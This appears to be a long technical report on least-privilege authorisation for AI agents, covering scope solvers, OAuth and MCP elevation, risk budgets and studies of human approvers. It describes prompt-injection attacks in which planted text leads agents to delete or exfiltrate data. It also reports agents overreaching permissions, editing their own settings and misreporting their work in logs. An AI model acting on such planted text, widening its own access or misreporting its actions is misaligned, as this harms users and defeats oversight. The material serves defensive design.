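Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately would have given A and B and missed the minimum. Zhu and colleagues warn against this shortcut because real scopes overlap a great deal. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 methods they examined could be authorised in more than one way.

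But C lets the agent delete events, while A and B only let it read. Most users would surely prefer A and B. The solver chooses C because it only counts methods, so deleting an event is treated as no worse than reading a guest list. Zhu and colleagues allow for other cost models, and if deletion counted as 5 instead of 1, C's total would be 7 and the solver would choose A and B. The mathematics can't determine how much worse deletion is, so somebody has to decide.

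This also happens with real permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, looked for tasks with several minimal sufficient grants, none of which is contained in another. One such task is reading a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. The `bigquery` scope is enough, and allows 286 methods across 10 services, including ones that write. The `cloud-platform.read-only` scope is also enough, but allows 565 methods across 27 services, so choosing the scope with fewer methods means choosing the one that can write.

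From Microsoft's and Google's published permission tables, Xu found that about 30% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, which provides access to Microsoft's office and administration services, have no unique minimal grant. The same is true of 3.2% of tasks built from Google's resources. Microsoft assigns nearly every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but these levels often don't help to choose between minimal grants. Two grants that suffice for one administrative task both have level 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses at which a program can request an operation) and the other 11.

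Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these percentages don't show how often agents meet the problem in practice. They suggest that choosing "the least privilege for this task" sometimes means choosing between different risks. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. ToolPrivBench, the benchmark of over-privileged tool choices, contains few such cases because its reviewers discarded scenarios where the difference in privilege was ambiguous.

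MiniScope also takes the plan as given. If planted text has added "delete this email" to the plan, the solver will calculate the smallest permission that allows the deletion, and the user has to notice the addition. A scope is coarser than a Progent rule. Permission to send Slack messages usually covers every recipient in the workspace, whereas Progent can restrict the recipient to one person.

### Why enforcement has to sit outside the model

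Writing the permission set into the agent's instructions doesn't enforce it, because an attacker's text can still override those instructions. According to Silverlock, "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." Even so, telling the agent to read issues in one repository and do nothing else may well improve its behaviour.

The software that carries out the model's tool calls can refuse them. Pi, the coding toolkit on which *Authority Is Not a String* builds CapScope, announces each tool call before running it, so CapScope can cancel the call. MiniScope goes further by giving the agent only a session token and substituting the user's real credential after checking the call. Otherwise, a manipulated agent could submit a harmless plan, obtain the credential and use it for something else.

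Many agents lack such a check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. These frameworks let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default they don't check whether each call is authorised. An agent given a tool to read files in one folder might therefore read any file the tool can reach.

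Checking tool calls isn't enough if the agent has other ways to act. Developers often combine the check with a sandbox and a scoped token. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach on the machine and over the network. A scoped token is a credential that a service accepts only for certain operations.

| Control | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
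| Check on each tool call | The tools the agent uses and the arguments it gives them | Actions by another route, such as a program that contacts GitHub directly |
| Sandbox | The files, programs and network addresses within reach | What the agent does at a service the sandbox lets it contact |
| Scoped token | Operations and resources at one service, by whatever route the request arrives | Local files, other services, and harmful uses within the token's scope |

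If a coding assistant can run commands, a check on GitHub's tools won't stop it from using a token it finds in a configuration file. A sandbox could hide the file. If it doesn't, the assistant still couldn't change any code with a token that can only read issues, and a limit on network destinations would stop it from sending what it reads to an attacker's server.

The network limit alone is a poor substitute for the other two. Traffic to GitHub is encrypted, so network equipment can usually identify a request's destination but not whether the request reads an issue or deletes a repository. Silverlock therefore recommends controls in both places, built so that a fault in one doesn't disable the other. Microsoft similarly advises each service to recheck the agent's role and scope on every call, in case the software that sent the call failed to.

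The way a developer installs a control can also leave gaps. Progent can run as a separate proxy, so a developer can protect an existing agent without changing its code. But an agent's built-in tools may bypass the proxy, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't protect those that do. A rule that allows a general command-line tool also leaves a gap, because it allows nearly anything unless the checker can interpret the command.

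### When the starting set is too small or too large

People soon complain when the starting set of permissions is too small, but a set that is too large can go unnoticed because the task still succeeds. This is the reasoning behind fail-safe defaults. Developers who judge permissions by whether the agent works will therefore tend to grant too many.

Language models seem to make the same mistake. Zhu and colleagues gave five models plans and the table of scopes, and asked for the least privilege each plan needed. Three commercial models from 2025 matched the solver in 70–83% of cases overall, and two open models matched it in 20–34%. The commercial models chose too much privilege more often than too little, which they rarely did except with Outlook's mail and calendar, where the scope names are misleading. For plans involving several applications, Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices allowed 1.47 times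 as many methods as the solver's on average, and GPT-5's allowed 1.12 times as many.

These figures depend on MiniScope's way of counting. In the invented calendar service, a model that sensibly chose the two read-only scopes would count as over-privileged. Xu avoids this by comparing grants on four measures: the operations they allow, the writes they allow, the services they reach and the administrative powers they give. When six recent models chose from lists of sufficient grants, 99.0% of their choices were minimal, meaning that no other sufficient grant allowed only part of what the chosen one allowed. But in 22.1% of cases, another option was at least as good on all four measures.

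People who set permissions in advance also grant more than is needed. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors request with the actions those connectors support, and found six connectors that requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's interface presented its Gmail connector as read-only, but the connector could modify and delete email. It obtained permission for 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. *SkillScope* (2026) reports a similar problem in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. An automated analysis identified 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or nearly 10%, as taking actions beyond what the user's task required.

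A smaller set of permissions isn't always better, since an agent with no permissions would stop every attack but could do no work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging a least-privilege system by the attacks it prevents, its false denials, the demands it makes on the user and the delay it adds. There is no agreed way to do this yet, which makes it hard to compare systems like Progent and MiniScope.

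The Model Context Protocol also recommends that an agent start with few permissions and request more. In Google's tables, Xu found that acquiring permissions one step at a time led to the smallest set for the whole workflow in about 99% of 23,448 generated cases, so the agent rarely ended up with more permissions than if it had planned the whole job.

An owner can also correct the starting set from experience. Silverlock proposes comparing each task's permissions with those its runs used. If a permission goes unused over many successful runs, the system suggests removing it, and if the same denial keeps causing legitimate work to fail, it suggests adding the missing permission. A person decides whether to accept each suggestion, because an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency, and an attacker can make a forbidden request look routine by repeating it. Accepted changes apply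 only to future runs.

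## How does an agent's request for more authority get decided?

An agent can ask for more authority, but software outside the model should decide whether it gets any. That software applies a policy the agent's owner wrote in advance, and refers a request to a person only when the policy requires it.

Suppose a developer has given the issue summariser read-only access to issues in `acme/website` and now asks it to post its summary as a comment on issue 12. The agent can't write anything, so it needs a permission elevation.

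### One request from start to finish

1. The agent calls the tool for posting comments. The software that checks its tool calls finds no rule allowing this and refuses.
2. The software records a request to create one comment on issue 12 of `acme/website`, once, within the next ten minutes, as part of this run of the summary task. It fixes these details so that nobody can change them after approval.
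3. A policy engine, which is an ordinary program, compares the request with the owner's rules. It allows the request, denies it or sends it to an approver.
4. If the request goes to an approver, they see the recorded details and decide.
5. A credential issuer creates a token that permits this operation and as little else as possible. It gives the token to the software that runs the tool, not to the model.
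6. The software posts the comment, and the token expires.
7. A log keeps the request, the decision, who or what made it, and the result.

| Step | What has to be trustworthy | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The checker, or the service that receives the call | The agent acts without asking |
| Record | The software that writes the request down | The approver agrees to one action and the agent carries out another |
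| Policy | The policy engine and the place that stores its rules | The agent edits the rules, as Amp could edit its own settings |
| Approval | The approver, and the screen on which they answer | The agent approves its own request |
| Credential | The issuer | Approval for one comment produces a token for the whole account |
| Expiry | The issuer, and the service that checks the token | The token still works after the job |
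| Log | The log's storage | Nobody can reconstruct what happened |

The model does not appear in the middle column. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa assume that an attacker may control the planner (the part of the agent that chooses its actions), everything it reads, any sub-agents, and any language model that advises on requests. They also distrust tool servers. A server can use the full scope of any credential it holds, whatever the agent asked it to do, which is another reason to issue narrow credentials.

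Silverlock adds two safeguards. The credential works only with a cryptographic key that the model never receives, so a leaked credential is useless by itself. The log takes its entries from the components that enforce the policy rather than from the agent, because an attacker who can influence what an agent does can also influence its account of what it did.

A refusal should include an explanation the agent can use. In the design by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, the agent learns which limit it hit and whether there is an option that needs less authority, such as returning the summary as text. Without an explanation, the agent may try a more powerful tool, as agents in ToolPrivBench did after errors.

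### Which requests need a person?

A policy can sort requests by whether anyone can undo the action, how much it reaches and how sensitive the data is. For the coding assistant, the result might look like this:

| Request | Can anyone undo it? | Reach | Sensitivity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the website's public code | There is nothing to undo | One repository | Public | Allow for an hour |
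| Add a label to an issue | Yes | One issue | Public | Allow for 20 minutes |
| Post a public comment | Only partly, since people may have read it | Anyone online | Depends on the text | Ask each time |
| Read a private repository | No, because the contents stay in the model's input | One repository | Private | Ask |
| Delete a repository | Perhaps not | Everybody who uses it | Varies | Refuse |
| Publish something after reading private data | No | Anyone online | Private | Refuse |

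Platforms already supply part of this ordering. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa point to GitHub, which ranks its repository roles from Read to Admin, and to Amazon's cloud service, which classifies every action as listing, reading, tagging, writing or managing permissions. But these scales mainly measure what an operation can change. Reading a public introduction and reading a file of salaries both count as reading, so the policy needs a separate label for sensitive data.

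Commercial products for managing powerful accounts use a similar system called just-in-time elevation, in which a person or agent holds extra authority only while a job requires it. According to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, products from Microsoft and Apono grant time-limited elevation automatically, grant it after approval or deny it, depending on the role or its sensitivity.

The last two requests in the table belong above a ceiling, which no approver can lift during a task. An approver who is halfway through a job wants to finish it, and usually sees one request rather than everything the agent has done. A request to open a public pull request looks routine unless the approver remembers that the agent read a private repository an hour earlier. If the approver could lift the ceiling, an attacker would need to mislead them only once. Lifting it instead requires a policy change, which is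 slower and can involve other people. In the design by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, the agent's owner sets the envelope and the organisation's security staff set the ceiling, so neither can grant access to the whole system alone.

Silverlock's design is stricter. A person can approve a high-risk action that falls within the task's original limits, but nobody can widen those limits while the task is running. Anyone who wants the agent to do more has to start a new task in a fresh environment. The limits can also shrink as the agent works. In his example, a finance agent compares a payment company's report with two ledgers each night, and starts with permission to contact the company's support desk. The software withdraws that permission before the confidential report reaches the model, and no approver can restore it during that run. When the agent then encounters a planted instruction in one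 ledger to attach the full account history to a support case, the software blocks the action.

These designs differ on whether a running task should ever gain authority. Silverlock's rule is easier to reason about, because nothing the agent reads after it starts can increase its authority. It suits a nightly job whose needs rarely change. Under this rule, a developer using a general coding assistant would have to restart it whenever a job needed more authority than expected. An envelope that lets the task gain authority is probably more practical there, although an attacker can exploit that too.

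Any firm ceiling will block some legitimate work. For example, a developer may have good reason to move private code into a public repository. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest either an exception that the owner approves for a single use, or a trusted process that removes anything sensitive and passes the result to a separate session. The exception is hard to reconcile with their claim that no request can exceed the ceiling. The trusted process avoids that conflict, but somebody has to build it and be confident that it works.

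### One action, a lease or "always allow"

The policy or the approver also has to decide how long the authority lasts. For example, the agent might need to post one comment every five minutes for an hour.

| | Single action | 20-minute lease | "Always allow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals for the 12 comments | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| How long the authority lasts | One call at a time | An hour in total | Until somebody removes the rule |
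| What an attacker who takes control later can do | Ask for another approval | Post until the lease ends | Post at any time |
| Best suited to | Actions that nobody can undo | A burst of similar, reversible actions | Routine actions with little at stake |

A lease works much like `sudo`, which lets a user run more commands for five minutes without re-entering a password. It reduces the number of approvals needed, but anything done during the lease relies on an earlier decision. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa therefore make leases shorter for more powerful operations. In their example, a lease lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The agent can also give the authority back before the lease ends.

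A lease may not end as soon as its token is cancelled, because services may keep a cached copy of the token for a while and requests already under way will finish. GitHub can issue tokens that last an hour and are limited to specific repositories and permissions. For a shorter lease, the issuer needs a way to cancel the token early, or a proxy that holds the token and stops using it when the lease ends.

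Choosing "Always allow" effectively changes the agent's baseline permissions, and users often choose it while trying to get past a prompt. The risk depends heavily on how much the rule covers. A permanent rule that lets the agent read issues in `acme/website` adds little risk, while one that covers every GitHub tool recreates the broad access of a classic GitHub token.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa would move the decision away from the prompt. If an agent has leased the same permission in a large enough share of its recent tasks, an audit proposes adding it to the baseline, and the owner decides. The audit also applies a separate policy on permanent authority, which can forbid an agent from keeping a permission that it may safely hold for ten minutes. Frequent use shows that the agent needs the permission, but not that the agent can safely hold it all the time.

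### What the standards can carry

OAuth divides the work between three parties. The client is the software that requests access, here the software around the agent. The authorisation server prompts the user for consent and issues tokens. The resource server holds the data and checks the tokens. Four specifications built on OAuth cover different parts of an elevation request.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the revision dated 28 July, covers the refusal. When an agent's token doesn't permit a call, the tool server should return an error like this one:

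```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="files:write"
```

The client then asks the authorisation server for a new token, which usually means sending the user to a consent page in a browser. If the user agrees, the client retries the call. It should try no more than a few times, and should track its attempts so that it doesn't keep asking for something the user has refused. When a server refuses a call, it should list all the scopes the operation needs at once, so that the user doesn't have to answer several prompts for one action.

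This process lets an agent start with few permissions, but it doesn't remove the ones the agent gains later. When the client requests a new scope, it also requests all its earlier ones, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. An agent that gains `files:write` for one file therefore keeps it for later calls, as long as the token lasts. A developer who wants a lease has to add a step for giving the scope back.

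The process also relies on the tool server to ask for the right amount of authority. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advise servers to start with low-risk scopes, avoid broad ones such as `full-access`, and log each elevation with an identifier that links related events. But they also recommend that a server's refusal include related scopes that "commonly work together", to reduce the number of prompts. If the first refusal lists no scopes, the client requests every scope the server advertises. The advertised list is supposed to be minimal, and the guidance warns that servers commonly make the mistake of publishing every possible scope in it.

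Authorisation is also optional under the protocol. A tool server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from the machine's settings. Many developers would run GitHub's server this way with a classic token, and the step-up process would then never start.

WorkOS, a company that sells login software, points out that the protocol also gives the server no standard way to require fresh confirmation from a person. If a user granted an agent the `admin:write` scope three hours ago and the agent now tries to delete a production database, the deletion goes ahead because the token is valid and its scope is sufficient. The protocol's step-up process handles missing permissions, whereas the policy described above may also require approval for actions the agent's permissions already cover.

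Client software may not support the process either. In the bug report *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the coding tool Cursor wrote that the only way to grant a missing scope was to log out completely and start again. This is a single report about a version from February, but it shows how a missing prompt could encourage a user to grant everything at the first login.

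Scopes are too coarse for the comment on issue 12. A scope can permit writing to issues, but usually can't name the issue. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a structured description that can. Their main example is a payment of €123.50 to a particular merchant's account. For the comment, an invented version could look like this:

```
{ "type": "issue_comment",
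  "locations": ["https://tracker.example/acme/website"],
  "actions": ["create"],
  "identifier": "issue-12" }
```

The authorisation server must reject a description that contains fields it doesn't recognise, so an agent can't add a condition that the server would ignore. A description covers every combination of the values it lists. A request to read and write contacts and photos covers all four combinations, so an agent that only needs to read contacts and write photos should send two descriptions. Lodderstedt and colleagues also point out that there is no standard way to determine which of two descriptions would give an agent more authority, because each service defines its own fields. Progent can send expansions for approval because its solver can compare policies, but an OAuth server would need its own comparison rules for each type of request.

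The user may be away from the computer when the request arrives, or the agent may be able to operate the browser that shows the consent page. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, describe a way to ask on a separate device. The method, known as CIBA, comes from settings such as bank branches and payment terminals:

1. The client sends a request directly to the authorisation server, with something that identifies the user.
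2. The server replies with an identifier for the request and the time at which it expires.
3. The server contacts the user, typically on their phone, where they log in and approve or refuse.
4. The client collects the token, either by checking back every few seconds or by waiting for the server to contact it. The identifier can produce a token only once.

The request can include a short code that appears on both devices, which helps the user match the prompt on their phone to the job in front of them. Because the client supplies this code, it is no evidence that the request is sensible, and the user needs the details to judge that. Lodderstedt and colleagues say their structured descriptions can be used in CIBA requests, and they require the server to show the user everything the client has asked for. A phone could therefore display the comment request along with its repository and issue.

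Once somebody has approved the request, the system needs a narrow credential. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) lets software trade one token for another. The software submits the developer's token, optionally with a token identifying the agent, and specifies the service and scope the new token should cover. In the first example, the new token lasts 60 seconds.

The authorisation server's policy decides whether the new token is narrower than the original, so the exchange alone doesn't guarantee it. Cancelling the original token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one, which is a good reason to keep the new token's lifetime short. If the request passed through several agents, the token can list them all, but the service must consider only the user and the current agent when it decides on access. A service that follows the standard therefore can't refuse a request on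 the grounds that a less trustworthy agent started it.

| Specification | What it adds to an elevation request | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | A refusal that names the missing scopes | Leases, and fresh approval of actions already permitted |
| Rich Authorization Requests | A precise description of the action and resource | What each field means, and how to compare two requests |
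| CIBA | Approval on a separate device | Which requests deserve a prompt |
| Token Exchange | A short-lived token that names the user and the agent | How narrow the token should be |

These parts don't yet form a complete system. The core Model Context Protocol rules build on about ten other standards, but not on Rich Authorization Requests, CIBA or Token Exchange, so a developer has to combine them. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that a typical deployment involves more than a simple exchange between a user and one application, which makes it harder to know whose decisions to trust. Two individual drafts, neither adopted as a standard, address other gaps. Lombardo (2025) would let a service describe exactly what authorisation a refused request lacks, beyond missing scopes. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, would standardise how tokens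 describe an agent acting for a user.

All four specifications leave the policy engine to decide whether a request is a good idea, and most of the policies described so far treat each request separately. A cautious owner may also want the decision to depend on how much authority the agent already holds and how often it has asked for more.

### Elastic least privilege

Under elastic least privilege, which Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa proposed in October 2026, an agent holds its baseline authority without drawing on a budget. It leases any authority beyond that, up to the edge of the envelope, and the issuer deducts a certain number of units from the budget for each minute of the lease. The agent can see these rates when it plans its work.

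The idea builds on earlier schemes for people. In 2004, JASON, a group of scientific advisers, proposed charging for access to secret documents in tokens that represented risk. Later researchers gave workers budgets for using powerful roles, but worried about burdening them with constant decisions about cost. That burden is not a problem for an agent's planner, which can compare prices at every step. But the planner has no built-in incentive to save, so the issuer has to enforce the budget.

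When an agent requests more authority, the issuer does the following:

1. It refuses if the request falls outside the envelope.
2. It refuses if granting the request would break the ceiling.
3. It works out the agent's new total cost per minute, and grants the lease if the remaining budget could pay that cost for a set period, which is ten minutes in the example.
4. Otherwise, it sends the request to the owner.

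To enforce the ceiling, every permission carries labels for the three properties in Meta's Agents Rule of Two: *U* for untrusted input, *S* for sensitive data, and *X* for changing something or communicating externally. No session may combine all three, and a session keeps each label even after the permission that brought it has expired. Sub-agents inherit the labels and share the budget, and only the issuer can start a new session, so an agent can't remove its labels or reset its budget by launching a copy of itself.

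The cost of all the leases an agent holds is:

cost per minute = *s* × Σ (*h* × *w*)

The sum runs over the leases. The weight *w* reflects what the operation can change. In the example, it is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier *s* rises as the session gets closer to the ceiling. If φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has, then *s* = 1 / (1 − φ).

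| Labels in the session, out of *U*, *S* and *X* | φ | *s* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | The issuer refuses |

Because *s* applies to every lease, a second label doubles the price of everything the agent already holds, which discourages it from assembling a dangerous combination in small steps.

The factor *h* raises the price of repeated requests. It starts at 1, and each earlier request, including refused ones, adds an amount that halves over time. In the example, a request adds 0.25 at first and 0.125 after 30 minutes. Asking twice in a day barely changes the price, but an agent stuck in a loop soon raises it to several times the normal level.

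The budget refills steadily up to a maximum. If it reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all the agent's leases at once. An agent that keeps authority it isn't using therefore risks interrupting its own task, which should give it a reason to return what it doesn't need.

#### A build fix and an attack

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa illustrate this with a coding assistant and 50 GitHub repositories. The user maintains one public repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones. The assistant's baseline lets it read issues in both public repositories, so every session starts with the label *U*. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute.

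The user asks the assistant to fix a failing build in the public repository they maintain. The assistant first leases permission to read the code, at 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. After six minutes it has found the problem and asks for permission to write. Writing to a public repository adds the label *X*, so *s* rises to 3. The recent read request raises *h* for the new lease to about 1.22, and the total is 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. Six minutes later the assistant has pushed the fix and returns both permissions.

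| | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read first, then write, then return both | 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 | 93 |
| Ask for both at the start and keep them for 20 minutes | 20 × 12 | 240 |

Under the careful plan, the assistant holds write access for 6 minutes instead of 20. Most of the reduction in units comes from returning the permissions early. If the assistant had requested both permissions at the start but returned them after 12 minutes, the total would have been 144 units, so waiting to request write access accounts for only about a third of the reduction.

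Later, the user asks for a summary of issues in the other public repository, and one contains planted instructions to collect and publish the user's private code. In this attack, the assistant obtains access to eight private repositories, one a minute. The first private repository adds *S* to the session, so *s* is again 3. Each request raises *h* for the next one, from 1.16 for the first repository to 2.97 for the eighth, and the total cost rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute.

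At the ninth request, about 450 units remain according to the formula, but ten minutes at the new rate would use nearly 590. The issuer sends this request to the owner and adds the next 21 to it as they arrive. The owner therefore has one decision to make instead of 22, and the combined request ought to look suspicious because it covers 22 private repositories during a job that only involves summarising issues. In the simulation nobody answers, and the request expires after 30 minutes.

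The eight leases use up the budget about ten minutes after the ninth request, and the issuer withdraws them all. The assistant tries twice to open a public pull request, once while it can read the private repositories and once after it has lost that access. The issuer refuses both times because the session still carries *U* and *S*.

This simulation illustrates a proposal that nobody has tested. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa chose the numbers to show how the model behaves, and the careful planner in the build fix is an assumption about how an agent might respond to prices. The result would differ with a larger budget or a slower attacker.

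#### What the budget guarantees

The budget sets a limit that holds however the agent behaves. Over any period, the sum of each lease's weight times how long the agent holds it can't exceed the starting budget plus refills and any extra the owner approves. With the example's settings and no extra, the limit for an hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900, enough to read 15 repositories for the whole hour at the base weight, or five if the session already has two labels.

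But this limits exposure, not harm. The assistant in the simulation had access to each of the eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to copy them. The budget stopped it from reaching more repositories, but only the ceiling kept the stolen code from becoming public.

The guarantees also hold only if every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer. A classic token in a configuration file would break this condition, because the agent could use it without spending any of its budget. The labels must also be correct. If somebody forgets that a tool can load images from the internet and leaves off the *X*, the ceiling will allow the combination it is supposed to prevent. An attacker can also spend the budget to block legitimate work, or use the prices to find out which repositories contain sensitive data.

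It is unclear whether agents would respond sensibly to prices. Privilege labels and instructions improved results on ToolPrivBench, which is mildly encouraging, but a running cost is a different kind of signal. An agent might ignore the price, or save units by abandoning the task. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose comparing agents that receive no signal, an instruction to use less privilege, visible prices alone, and visible prices with an enforced budget. If only the enforced budget made a difference, there would be little point in showing agents the prices.

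## Can approvers judge what they are asked to approve?

Approvers often can't judge what they are asked to approve. In a test with more than a thousand people, most approved a plainly dangerous command, and participants did worse after answering many earlier prompts. Part of the problem is attention, and part is that a request may not show what the agent is about to do. Better design can fix much of the problem of unclear requests.

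### Do people read the requests?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

This looks careless, but a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of a coding agent's requests are harmless. Let *d* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *m* the share of dangerous requests that users approve, and *f* the share of harmless requests that they refuse. Then:

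approval rate = (1 − *d*) × (1 − *f*) + *d* × *m*

If one request in 200 is dangerous, catching every dangerous request instead of none lowers a user's approval rate by only half a percentage point. An approval rate of 93% would then mean that users refused about 7% of harmless requests, and one could infer almost nothing about *m* from it.

Measuring *m* requires showing people requests that are known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

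Anthropic published this result to justify replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have few consequences for them. Developers protecting their own projects may well be more careful, but they would have to catch such commands at nearly four times the testers' rate to catch even half of them.

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python to run, which is close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

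*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had approval in advance, for example because the user had turned on a mode that allows everything. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. Some reports involved both. The sample contains only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often review works.

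Approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to repeated requests, is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four approval interfaces and summarises some of the earlier research. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Felt and colleagues found that few users paid attention to, or understood, the permissions an app listed before installation. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people tend to accept a consent dialog without thinking when it resembles familiar boilerplate. But in a 2013 study of browser security warnings, Akhawe and Felt found that how well a warning works depends strongly on its design.

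Approving quickly can also be a reasonable response to the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews with software practitioners. One participant often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. Another said that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of using it.

Users look harder at some requests than others. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and describe choices the user is likely to care about. But people may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate isn't evidence that they would notice a dangerous plan.

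### Can people tell when an agent has gone wrong?

Paying attention isn't always enough. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 303 people would notice that an agent was deceiving them. The participants used an agent for realistic tasks in nine scenarios, such as choosing the best job candidate. The researchers had compromised the agent in each scenario, for example with a hidden note in a candidate's CV, and did not present the study as a security test.

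Li and colleagues report that only 8.6% of participants perceived the attack and 2.7% correctly identified one, which is presumably a stricter measure. Yet 75.3% felt confident they could perceive the risks of AI. Technical experts were more susceptible in some scenarios, which Li and colleagues attribute to experts trusting the agent's process instead of checking the content. Warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. The more effective warnings interrupted the task and made the problem easy to check.

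These results suggest that an approver who has been working with a compromised agent will probably not suspect it when a permission request arrives. However, they concern deception throughout a task, so they don't directly measure how well people judge such requests.

Giving approvers more information about what the agent did may not help them much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Participants in at least the first two studies were employees of a large technology company. In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed the youth price because it couldn't find it, and only three of those participants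 noticed.

The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished tasks, some of which the agent had answered wrongly. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the process looked reasonable. Each kind of summary was used for different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

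Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. In the third study, the 12 participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study was too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy, but the increase in misplaced confidence is a good reason to test an approval screen before relying on it.

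*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar problem among 36 people who checked coding agents' work. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although the share of defects they found varied substantially.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research of this kind has people check answers in artificial tasks. There is much less evidence about people who supervise agents every day and may very rarely see a dangerous request.

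### Would fewer prompts help?

If repetition causes carelessness, reducing the number of prompts should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested one way of doing so with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action individually. A model reviewed the actions for the second group. The third group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information, setting each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never".

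The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with individual approval and 14.5 points lower than with the model.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to decide later whether to allow those actions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15.

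This is evidence that people don't automatically judge each request better when there are fewer of them. But the agent in the study overstepped on its own, without an attacker, and some participants may have been happy with an action they hadn't requested. Yan also compared whole designs, so the number of prompts was only one of several differences between the groups.

### Why the agent shouldn't describe its own request

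Even a careful approver can only judge what the request shows. Many approval prompts show a command but not its effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

An agent's explanation of its request in ordinary language is convenient for approvers when the agent is working properly, but the approval gate exists for cases where it isn't. A manipulated agent's explanation is no more reliable than a log it writes about itself.

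An honest agent can also describe its work wrongly. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart. A participant read the log and believed it, but the cart contained only two items.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares approval with two-factor authentication, in which a user proves their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a code on their phone. The second factor adds security only if an attacker who has the first can't get the second as well. If the user types both into the same fake website, the attacker has both. Similarly, approval adds little security if the agent writes the approval request and can influence the approver's answer.

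In one case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week red-team study of agents, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had asked for the reset, who was not the agent's owner.

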